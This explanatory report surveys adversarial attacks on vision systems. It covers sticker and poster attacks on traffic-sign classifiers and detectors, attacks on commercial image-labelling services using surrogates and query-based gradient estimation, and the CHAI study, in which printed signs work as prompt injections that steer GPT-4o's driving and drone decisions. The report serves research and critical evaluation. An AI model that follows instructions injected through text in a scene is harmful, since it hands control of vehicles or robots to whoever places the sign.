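# Adversarial attacks on deployed vision systems: the documented cases, from traffic signs to faces and licence plates

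## How a camera system reads a sign, and how it can be made to misread it

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to an object, scene or image file that makes recognition software give a wrong answer, usually while a person still reads it correctly. Since 2016 researchers, security firms and hobbyists have tried such attacks on cars that read road signs, services that recognise faces and objects, and cameras that read licence plates. Some targets were models that a research group had trained for its own experiment, and others were deployed systems, meaning products that customers already use. An attack that works on a research model may not work on a product, and much of the confusion about these attacks comes from treating the two kinds of target as the same.

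Traffic sign recognition (TSR) uses a camera to find road signs, then shows them to the driver or passes them to driving functions. It is one of a car's driver assistance systems (ADAS), which help the driver, who remains responsible. TSR is common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence of camera-based TSR at thirteen of them.

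### From camera image to car behaviour

The camera delivers a stream of single images, or frames. In each frame, the software has to find the places where a sign might be (detection) and work out which sign it is (classification). The research pipeline in *Rogue Signs* (2018) does these in separate steps. A shape-finding routine marks the circles in a frame, and the software cuts out each circle and passes it to a neural network, a model whose weights have been fitted to example images through training. Newer detectors do both jobs in one pass. Jia, Lu and colleagues explain in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that the widely used detector YOLO v5 gives three outputs for each candidate box: the probability that the box holds an object, a correction to the box's position, and a probability for each category of object. An attacker can target these outputs separately, lowering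 the object probability until the detector misses the sign or shifting the category probabilities so that it classifies a stop sign as something else.

A single frame is weak evidence, so many systems track a possible sign over several frames. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) describes usually using four frames and most often a Kalman filter, which predicts where the sign should appear next from its motion so far. Tracking lets the system discard a phantom sign that appears only once and keep a real sign that the detector misses once.

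The next check is the map. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes a prototype speed-sign reader that ran on an ordinary laptop and found about 90% of American and European signs, with less than one false sign in 150 minutes of driving. Its developers were already adding map data, because the map can supply the limit when a lorry hides the sign, and the camera can read roadworks limits that the map lacks. Carmakers now combine the two sources as well. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, in an older Model S manual, describes comparing the signs that the camera detects with GPS data. The Mazda MX-30 displays the stored limit when the camera does not recognise a sign, according to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*.

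That fallback can undo an attack that hides a speed limit, provided the map is right. It helps less against a sign that shows a false number. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for speed assistance in new cars. It treats the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art, but states that a real numerical sign should always take precedence over other information in the car. This rule is clearly right for roadworks, but a car that follows it will also use a convincingly altered sign instead of a correct map.

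Cars respond to a recognised sign in different ways. Mazda's *How to Use the Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* explains that a CX-30 displays a speed limit once it passes a recognised sign. The European rules let manufacturers choose between a function that warns a speeding driver and one that tries to hold the car at or below the limit. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a beta function that slows a Model Y to a stop at stop signs when the driver is using cruise control or Autosteer, Tesla's steering assistance. In the Model S manual, Tesla adds that the function relies primarily on the cameras and that the driver must still determine whether to stop. The same misread sign may therefore cause one car to show the wrong icon and another to travel at the wrong speed, leaving the driver to catch the error in both cases.

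Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tried to measure how much the later steps make up for detection errors. They printed altered stop signs from three published attacks, filmed them at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and recorded how often four detectors still found the sign in each distance band. They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and speed control. The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone, yet no attack made the simulated car cross the stop line in any of ten runs at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks failed at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had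 it in time.

The 71.2% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is a plain average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres that detector (YOLO v2, an older model) missed the unaltered sign too. Its miss rate for a clean stop sign, averaged the same way, is about 66%, so most of the apparent success came from the detector's failure to detect distant signs.

The chain is still not a reliable defence. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and the sign's apparent size on approach, the rate of stop-sign violations in simulation rose by around 70%.

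### Small changes that add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network mislabels because of hardly visible changes found by a search procedure. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only addition and multiplication, and a fast way to produce such images.

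Their explanation is easiest to follow with made-up numbers. A picture has 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A very simple classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the 10,000 products. A positive total means "stop sign", and a negative one means "something else". The weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01, and a photograph of a stop sign scores +0.6.

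The attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range and too little for most people to notice. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so every change lowers the score. The average reduction per pixel is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Over 10,000 pixels, that adds up to 1.0, so the score drops from +0.6 to −0.4 and the system no longer recognises the stop sign.

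In general the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The shift in the score therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though the change the eye sees in each pixel stays tiny. The changes add up because the attacker brightens or darkens each pixel in whichever direction pushes the score the same way. If the directions were chosen by coin toss, changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01 instead of 1.0.

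Real classifiers show the same pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate and raised that rate to 99% by changing each pixel's value by 0.25. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits. Random noise does far less. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Targeted changes with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread fooled a linear classifier every time.

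A deep network is not a simple sum, so the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the network's error. Goodfellow and his co-authors' explanation for why this works, that deep networks behave almost linearly near a given picture, is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that many separate linear regions tend to lie between an original image and its adversarial version. The worked example is exact for a linear classifier but gives only an intuition for a deep network, although the attack it inspired works well enough.

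### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Attacks can cause three kinds of error. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign or object. If it misses a stop sign, a car may drive through a junction without stopping. An appearing attack makes the system report something that is not there, such as a phantom stop sign, which may make a car brake on an open road. A misclassification attack makes the system report a real sign as another kind, and it is targeted if the attacker chooses which kind. The stop-sign stickers of 2017, still the best-known case, were a misclassification attack.

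An attack that hides a sign from a tracking system has to keep working through most of the car's approach, while one that creates a phantom sign has to work for only a short run of frames. Hiding a sign is even harder in some production cars, which keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its full design and weights, so can compute the gradient directly, while a black-box attacker has neither. Jia and colleagues describe a black-box attacker on the road as someone who doesn't know the model's structure and can't get into the car's internal network, but has free access to the traffic sign.

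An attacker who lacks access to the target model usually prepares the pattern on a surrogate, a model they can access, and then tries it unchanged on the target. This is called a transfer attack. In their 2024 work on commercial cars, Wang and colleagues treat it as the most realistic threat, since carmakers keep their software closed and no general method exists for reconstructing it. Transfer between models was one of the surprising findings of 2013, but it was uneven from the start. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six models and showed them to the other five, error rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

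Some attacks avoid the need for inside knowledge in other ways. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) classes the 2017 sticker method as white-box, but lists several black-box attacks on sign recognition that use lasers, shadows or the rolling shutter (the line-by-line readout of many camera sensors).

### Paper, ink and daylight

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) defines physical attacks as those that reach the model through a physical medium, and lists efficacy, repeatability, low cost and stealth as the measures of a practical attack. Achieving all four at once is hard. The attacker in the worked example controlled every pixel, but an attacker on a street controls only the surface of one sign and cannot control the background, the weather or the camera.

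A brightness change of one hundredth is unlikely to survive an office printer. The pattern has to be printed and then captured by a camera, and Jia and colleagues describe how it weakens along the way. From a distance the sign covers few pixels, so fine detail disappears. A slanted view distorts the pattern, and changing light shifts its colours. The researchers cite a 2021 attack that worked only within 5 metres, a distance a moving car covers in less than half a second.

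The standard way to handle these disturbances is to simulate them while searching for an adversarial pattern. Expectation over transformation, a method developed by Athalye and colleagues, looks for a pattern that works on average over many random rotations, sizes and perspectives. Jia and her colleagues added blur and loss of resolution to this method to imitate a car's camera. They then tested the printed signs in more than 1,000 video clips, at distances up to 30 metres and angles up to 60 degrees to either side, in sun, under cloud and at night.

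Making an attack more robust also makes it more visible, so most physical attacks use bold patches or whole printed posters instead of the invisible changes used in 2013. A passer-by can see that something is on the sign, but can still read it.

### Questions to put to every case

Reports of a "hacked" car or a "blinded" camera can describe very different events. Five questions sort them.

- Was the target a research model or a product on sale? For a product, the model year and software version matter too, because a later update may change the result.
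- Did the attack fool single frames or the whole system? The per-frame success rate is the share of camera images in which the model errs. System-level success means that the finished product gives the wrong result when it counts. For a stop sign that moment comes before the car passes it; for a speed limit, in the cars that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024, it comes as the car goes by.
- Did the car or its user act on the error? A wrong symbol on the dashboard is a failure of recognition, and it becomes dangerous only if the car changes speed or the driver believes it.
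- Was it a test or a real attack? Sign readers also fail without any attacker. Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* warns of errors from dirty, faded or bent signs, and even from stickers on the back of the vehicle ahead. A misreading on a public road is therefore no proof of sabotage.
- Has anyone else reproduced it? When Wang and colleagues set out to repeat three well-known sign attacks for their 2024 tests, none of the original teams had released its code, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers and from correspondence. On the research models first used, two came out within about three percentage points of the published success rates (60.5% against 63.5%, and 98.7% against 98.8%). The third did better than its inventors had reported, at 84.5% against 60.5%.

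## Experiments on research models that were reported as attacks on cars

The best-known picture in this field shows a stop sign with a few black and white stickers, which a neural network labelled as a 45 mph speed limit. It comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), who trained the network themselves and did not test any car's sign reader. They tested whether an attacker who can alter only the sign, not the camera or the background, can choose what a classifier reports from many distances and angles. They called their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2.

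### How RP2 designs a sticker

RP2 turns the design of a sticker into a search for the smallest value of a sum. The program begins with some change to the sign's colours, written δ, and adjusts it step by step to shrink

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over all views i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

The last term makes the pattern fool the classifier, f. The attacker chooses a wrong label, y*, such as "Speed Limit 45", and the loss, J, gets smaller as the classifier's output gets closer to that label. The program averages the loss over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, so a pattern that works only from straight ahead has a high average loss. Tᵢ keeps the pattern aligned with the sign, so if the sign leans in one photograph, the program tilts the pattern by the same amount.

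RP2 uses photographs of real signs as well as simulated variations, whereas expectation over transformation relies on simulated views alone. Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation could miss physical effects, so they photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light. To add variety, they cropped the photographs at random, changed their brightness and distorted their geometry.

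M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the classifier's input. Multiplying δ by M erases every change outside the area marked with ones, which confines the attack to the stickers. To choose that area, the team first let the program alter the whole sign, under a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes, to see where the classifier was most sensitive. It then placed sticker-shaped masks on those spots and ran the search again. Some masks were shaped like graffiti, in the hope that passers-by would take the result for ordinary vandalism.

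The term λ‖M·δ‖ penalises large changes, and a higher λ produces a fainter pattern. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies the colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products. Suppose a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1). Mid-grey would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while black would score 0 × 1 = 0. Printable colours therefore add no penalty, and the search moves towards colours that the printer can reproduce.

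RP2 is a white-box attack, which means it requires inside knowledge of the model. Eykholt and colleagues defended this choice partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model. That was optimistic, given how closed carmakers keep their software. In 2017, they called how well RP2 would work without inside knowledge "an open question".

### Fifteen camera positions and a drive past the sign

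The team built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers (layers that scan a picture for local patterns), sorted American signs into 17 classes and got 91% of its test pictures right. The team trained GTSRB-CNN, which reached 95.7% accuracy, on a German collection, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to put stickers on. Both networks received small pictures already cropped to the sign, and neither could find a sign in a street scene.

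For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from fifteen positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted a success only if the network gave the attacker's chosen label and had classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove past it on a straight track at up to 20 mph. They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on the result. They reasoned that an autonomous car would probably classify only some of its frames and use the majority result.

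| Classifier | Change to the sign | Label the attacker wanted | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster covering a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti-style stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract black and white stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Poster with an altered arrow, right-turn sign | Stop | 73.3% | – |
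| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high for a handful of stickers, but they rest on little data. The 100% for abstract stickers comes from only fifteen positions, and some of the margins were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The graffiti version failed at four of the five positions closest to the sign. The tests are also weak evidence about braking. The farthest position was 40 feet (about 12 metres) from the sign, less than the simulated car of Wang and colleagues needed to brake from 30 mph, so a car at that speed would have had to start braking before it reached any of the fifteen positions.

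The drive-by videos cover a more useful range of distances, and a majority vote over the sampled frames would have given the result the attacker wanted. But a person drove the car, the videos were filmed on a phone, and the network was given only the cropped frames.

Cropping is the weakest point of the design. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that they "manually controlled the cropping of each image" so that the altered signs would line up with the clean pictures RP2 had used to compute the stickers. They later repeated the abstract-sticker attack with partly random crops that still contained most of the sign. This evidently reduced the attacker's control over the label, with the chosen one coming out 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but the classifiers still mislabelled 90% and 100% of the images respectively.

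The method also worked on a network other than the team's own. Inception-v3, a ready-made classifier for everyday objects, labelled a microwave oven with a single sticker on it as a phone in 90% of the test positions. The method also made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4%.

The paper is inconsistent about how far its results apply to real cars. It aims to raise awareness of "the risks that future physical learning systems might face", and it puts attacks on detectors outside its scope. Yet it also argues that high rates in both kinds of test make an attack "likely to be successful in commonly experienced physical conditions for cars". That claim uses results from hand-cropped frames to predict how a whole vehicle would behave. A reader who sees "drive-by test" and "84.8%" but misses the passage on cropping could easily imagine a car misreading a sign in five frames out of six,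 although the experiment had no such car.

### The dispute over detectors

Within months, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a car has little use for a network that can only label a neatly cropped sign, because the car must find the sign first. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the attack team's pictures and drive-by videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the unaltered ones, whether the attackers had used posters or stickers. The detectors, especially YOLO, had more trouble with small, distant signs, but YOLO improved when the attack team supplied its videos in full resolution.

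Lu and colleagues offered several reasons why RP2 stickers fooled classifiers but not detectors. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing the image to a standard format removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the classifier was never tested on the variation that RP2 was designed to withstand. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a sticker covers a good part of the evidence, while each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64 pixels. Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely. The usual scoring accepts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A sticker pattern may therefore appear in a different part of the box from one frame to the next, and it has to work in every position.

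The last point seems the strongest, because software crops a sign less neatly than a person does, and this affects even two-step readers with a separate classifier, like the one in *Rogue Signs*. The random-crop results of Eykholt and colleagues partly answer it by showing that the attack still works after some displacement, but they do not show that it works with a detector in place.

The rebuttal also has gaps. Lu and colleagues published example frames and videos but no detection rates, and declared the effects so strong that significance testing was pointless. Their YOLO detector had been trained on MS-COCO, a general image collection whose categories include stop signs but not speed limits, so it could not have made the misclassification that the stickers were designed to cause. In effect, they tested whether stickers designed to make one network misclassify a sign would hide the sign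 from another. The failure shows that these particular stickers did not transfer, but it is much weaker evidence about stickers designed for a detector from the start.

Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. A few months earlier, they had filmed their own adversarial stop signs outdoors and found that the pattern barely affected the detector (*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, 2017). OpenAI responded with a cat picture that stayed misclassified at many sizes and angles, but this attack was also on a classifier rather than a detector.

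The sceptics were right to put "currently" in their title. In December 2017, three of the four published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, in which they fooled Faster R-CNN and YOLO, although they needed large changes. Eykholt's group then rebuilt its method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) and conceded that its original kind of sticker was not enough to fool detectors.

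A detector is difficult to fool because it makes many predictions for each image. YOLO v2 divides the scene into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in total, each with probabilities for 80 kinds of object. If the attacker suppresses "stop sign" in one box, a neighbouring box can still report it. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe a new loss that lowers the probability of "stop sign" across all the predictions at once. The group used it to make posters and stickers that caused the detector to miss a real stop sign, which it called a "disappearance attack" (a hiding attack in this report). In its "creation attack", inconspicuous stickers caused the detector to report stop signs that did not exist.

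*ShapeShifter* (2018) used a similar attack on Faster R-CNN, the detector that had performed best against the 2017 signs. The paper admits that a person would probably notice its patterns, and that a trained person might even guess their purpose, but argues that nobody would mistake the sign for anything other than a stop sign. It adds that the detector misread some stop signs that no attacker had touched, including signs with graffiti and signs partly hidden by the weather.

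By the end of 2018, Eykholt and colleagues had shown that a few stickers can make a classifier misread a sign if the attacker knows the model's weights. Lu and colleagues had shown that the same stickers did not fool ordinary detectors, and a later survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), still described the 2017 signs as not currently dangerous to detectors, which it considered more common in autonomous vehicles. The 2018 experiments showed that detectors could be fooled too, but the patterns were more conspicuous. None of these teams had tested the sign reader of a car on sale. The security firm McAfee later did so with tape on a speed limit sign, and Wang and colleagues tried RP2 on several commercial cars.

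*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a different objection, that the sticker attack takes much more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign, knocking it down or covering it with a picture of another sign. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they ought to have. A self-driving car therefore has to handle a missing stop sign safely anyway, and a car that can do so already has much of the protection it needs against an attack that hides the sign from its vision system.

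This argument is persuasive for stop signs, where the safe response is to approach the junction cautiously whatever the camera detects. It is less persuasive for attacks that add something to the scene, because a car prepared for missing signs is not necessarily prepared for false ones. Stickers may also stay in place longer than a bag, because human drivers can still read the sign and have less reason to report it.

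### Printed commands for vision-language models

In January 2026, another experiment on research models was reported as an attack on cars. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used signs with ordinary words on them instead of strange patterns. It targeted vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and answer in text. Some research systems use such a model to name the next manoeuvre from a road scene. If the model treats words in the scene as an instruction, anyone holding up a sign can give it orders. Security researchers call the equivalent attack on chatbots prompt injection.

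A sign's effect can depend on its colours as well as its words. In one example, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, and the model correctly chose to stop despite a sign that read "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word, the model chose to drive on. CHAI automates the search for effective signs. The attacker's language model proposes short commands, a program pastes each one into a set of pictures, and the target's answers guide the next proposal. A second program then samples combinations of colour and wording from the resulting list of about ten phrases, keeps the most successful ones and samples more like them. The attacker must be able to query the target model and know its operator's standing instructions, but does not need access to its weights.

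The team attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B, in three tasks. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), gave one success rate for each task, all for GPT-4o.

The 81.8% is the share of pictures for which the model named the driving action the attacker wanted. This test used DriveLM, a research system that asks the model a series of questions about six camera pictures and then requests a driving action. The pictures came from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and a program had inserted the signs, so no vehicle was moving. The 95.5% comes from CloudTrack, software with which a drone looks for a vehicle that matches a description. It is the share of simulated pictures in which the model picked a decoy, such as a civilian car with "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" written on it. In 68.1% of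 cases, a drone that had to make an emergency landing chose a crowded roof over an empty one. One version of the paper's results table gives 92% for CloudTrack and 72.75% for landing, with the same driving figure.

These percentages mean little unless we know how often the model makes the same choice without an attack. On driving pictures that the attackers had not used in their search, the sign clearly affected GPT-4o, which named the dangerous action in about 82% of cases with the sign and 2% without it. InternVL did so in 51% of cases with the sign but also in 33% without any attack, which means that much of the attack's apparent success came from mistakes the model already made.

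The researchers used a real vehicle, a small robot car in the corridors of a university building. They printed the signs, placed them in front of its camera and let the model decide whether to continue or stop. GPT-4o's rate of wrong decisions rose from about 4% to 88% when the sign was on another robot vehicle, and to 92.5% when it was elsewhere in the scene. InternVL's rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. In one case GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but then treated a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" as an indication that moving forward was safe. This is good evidence that printed words still work as an attack when seen through a camera, in uneven light and from a changing viewpoint, though the experiment tested only general-purpose models connected to a robot.

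The CHAI results do not transfer directly to cars on sale. Burbano and colleagues state that the attack is impossible against simpler perception networks, because it works only where a language model reads the scene and issues the commands. A conventional sign reader that chooses from a fixed list of signs cannot act on a written sentence. The search also requires many queries to the target and knowledge of its instructions, which the maker of a closed system would have little reason to provide. The paper justifies using off-the-shelf models on the grounds that some commercial vehicles allow them, but it leaves models tuned for driving to future work.

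Public accounts left out much of this detail, starting with the UC Santa Cruz announcement. It gave the DriveLM result as "81.8% success on driverless cars", although it also explains that the driving tests used photographs and a small robot car. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes the simulations and the robot correctly, but its headline mentions neither. Gadget Review's *Researchers Show Self-Driving Cars Can Be Tricked by a Simple Printed Sign* goes further and suggests that readers reconsider their trust in AI-powered transport. The Drive (2026) was more careful and mentioned "three invented scenarios", simulations and a miniature car.

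The University of Florida announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated patterns confuse stereo cameras, pairs of cameras that judge distance by comparing two views. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system calculated that part of that vehicle was close enough to trigger braking. They worked with simulations and with a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test facility. The announcement does not name any production car.

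## Tests on commercial image services and face recognition

Carmakers restrict access to their sign-recognition systems, but anyone with an account can use a commercial image service. A customer's program sends a picture through the service's application programming interface (API) and receives labels for it. Researchers began attacking these services in 2016, the year before the stop-sign stickers. They could see the labels but not the model's weights, so they had to find the gradient another way.

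### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built a surrogate model from little more than the labels the target returned. The attacker they assume has no large training set and knows only what kind of task the target performs, in this case reading handwritten digits.

The attacker starts with a few examples, such as ten pictures of each digit, and sends them to the target for labelling. A network on the attacker's own computer then learns to reproduce those labels. A hundred pictures are too few for this, so a program makes new ones from the old:

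new picture = old picture + λ × sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of the surrogate's score for the label that the target returned. The sign function reduces it to +1 or −1 for each pixel, and λ is the size of the step, a tenth of the brightness range in these tests. Each new picture is thus a step in the direction that changes the surrogate's score fastest, where the attacker most needs to know whether the target's label changes too. The attacker has the target label the new pictures, retrains the surrogate on the larger collection and repeats. The collection doubles each time, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues had first tried random noise as extra queries, but a surrogate could not learn from it.

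Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker uses the fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues to compute adversarial examples on it and, as in any transfer attack, sends them to the target.

The surrogate does not have to classify digits accurately, as long as it switches from one label to another in roughly the same places as the target. The team trained one starting from digits they had written on a laptop trackpad, and it classified only 67% of a standard test set correctly. A network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained and ran neural networks for its customers, still misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits made with that surrogate. A surrogate trained starting from 150 digits of the standard test set did better, with 81.20% accuracy and an 84.24% success rate against the target.

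Eight hundred queries were enough to train a useful surrogate for models hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's model misread 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misread 88.94%, while both misread about 8% of unaltered digits. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values much like the simple stop-sign classifier in the worked example. The surrogate was also a logistic regression, which probably helped the attack.

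Each of the three companies' software had automatically trained a model on pictures that Papernot and colleagues uploaded from MNIST, a standard research collection of handwritten digits. At MetaMind this took 50,000 digits and 36 hours. The researchers could neither see nor change the training method, so the experiment was a fair trial of an attack without inside knowledge. But the companies did not offer these models to the public, and no customer depended on them. The team pointed out that it had caused no damage because it had created the models for its own account. It told all three companies about the attack, but the paper mentions no reply.

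The changes were also large. To get the reported rates, the attack shifted each pixel by 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range, although people can still read the digits. In tests on a model the team had trained itself, a shift of 0.5 fooled the target 85.22% of the time and a shift of 0.25 only 22.35%. As the changes grew, MetaMind's network came to label most digits as 4s or 8s, but the attacker did not choose those labels.

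Papernot and colleagues tried to defend a model on Google's service by adding altered digits to its training pictures. The model still misread every adversarial digit that a six-round surrogate produced. This was a crude version of the defence, because the service did not let them generate new altered digits at each step of training, so they ran the full version on their own model. When they trained it against changes of 0.3, attacks of the same size transferred only 1.31% of the time. The same attacks succeeded 38.54% of the time against a model trained on changes half as large, so the defence worked only if the training had anticipated attacks of that strength.

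### The companies' own recognisers

A test on Clarifai, a company that sells image labelling, came closer to an attack on a product as customers use it. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) prepared the attack without querying Clarifai's model or knowing its design, training pictures or full list of labels. They used freely available networks as surrogates, all trained on the public image collection ImageNet, and searched for pictures that fooled several of them at once. A pattern that fools one network may depend on a peculiarity of that network, so a pattern that fools several is more likely to fool another.

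The team submitted 100 original photographs, which Clarifai labelled correctly, and 400 altered versions. Half of the altered pictures were designed to get any wrong label, and most of these worked. The other half were designed to get a particular label. Of the 100 targeted pictures made with a single surrogate, 57 received labels unrelated to the original subject, but only 2 received labels close to the target. With four surrogates, the figures rose to 76 and 18. Clarifai labelled one picture of rosehips, altered to be identified as a stupa (a Buddhist monument), as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

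Transfer therefore worked well for causing errors but poorly for producing a chosen label. The researchers acknowledge that even the 18% depends on their own judgement of which labels were close enough. In one published example, they altered a photograph of a viaduct to be labelled as a window screen, and Clarifai returned "window" and "wall" but also "old" and "decoration". The main result, that transfer causes errors, is better supported because ordinary noise does not explain it. When the team added random noise of similar strength to the same photographs, each of its own networks still classified more than 66% of them correctly. When the pictures were altered to fool one network, the other networks classified 5% to 39% correctly.

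Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did without a surrogate and estimated the gradient from the target's scores. The obvious way is to change one colour value at a time and see how the score moves. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, that takes 536,406 queries for a single estimate. Ilyas and colleagues changed all the values at once, with random patterns:

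gradient ≈ 1/(2nσ) × sum over i of [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ

In this formula x is the picture, each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise, n is the number of patterns, σ makes the patterns faint, and P is the score for the label that the attacker wants. If adding a pattern raises the score for "dog" and subtracting it lowers the score, the difference in brackets is positive and the estimate shifts towards that pattern. A pattern that doesn't affect the score adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate from a batch of 50 noisy pictures was rough but good enough to follow.

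Google Cloud Vision, Google's ready-made labelling service, returned scores only for its top labels, so an attacker who started from a photograph of skiers had no score for "dog" to increase. The team started instead with a photograph of a dog. Their program gradually blended in the skiing picture, adjusting the pixels after each step to keep "dog" on the list. The final picture looked like the skiers, but Cloud Vision labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The label "skiing" no longer appeared, though "snow" remained at 84% and "winter" at 67%.

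This is a single published example, and the paper does not say how many queries it took. The query counts people quote from the paper come from attacks on a research model, Inception-v3. The same kind of attack succeeded on that model for 93.6% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the model returned only its top label, without a score, the median rose to 2.7 million. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the first attack would cost about $113 and the second about $6,500, so a fee discourages an attacker mainly when the service also withholds its scores.

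Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions. In a 2017 draft, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, they announced the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed system, although Liu and colleagues had already reported some targeted successes on Clarifai. In the 2018 paper, they claim only the first such attack on Google Cloud Vision. They also warn against confusing that service with the Google Cloud Prediction API, which Papernot and colleagues had attacked. Google trained Cloud Vision on its own data, whereas customers of the Prediction API supplied the training data.

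*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines surrogate models with queries to the target. The attacker prepares a picture on 20 surrogates, checks the target's response and adjusts each surrogate's weight. On 100 photographs that Cloud Vision had labelled correctly, the attack changed the top label in 91% of cases, with an average of 2.9 queries. An earlier method had needed 8. The task was easier than Ilyas and colleagues' because any new top label counted as a success. Cloud Vision usually returns about ten labels per picture, so a change from one apt label to another would also have counted. Even so, limiting the number of queries would do little to stop an attack that needs about three.

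The CHAI experiments on GPT-4o showed that commercial models taking both pictures and text as input can be attacked over the same kind of connection.

### Printed glasses and Face++

An attacker may try to avoid being recognised by a face recognition system (dodging) or to pass for a particular person (impersonation), which is the targeted version of the attack. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, presented in October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attempted both with printed spectacle frames. Their work has become the standard example of adversarial fashion, and reports on it often treat two separate experiments as one.

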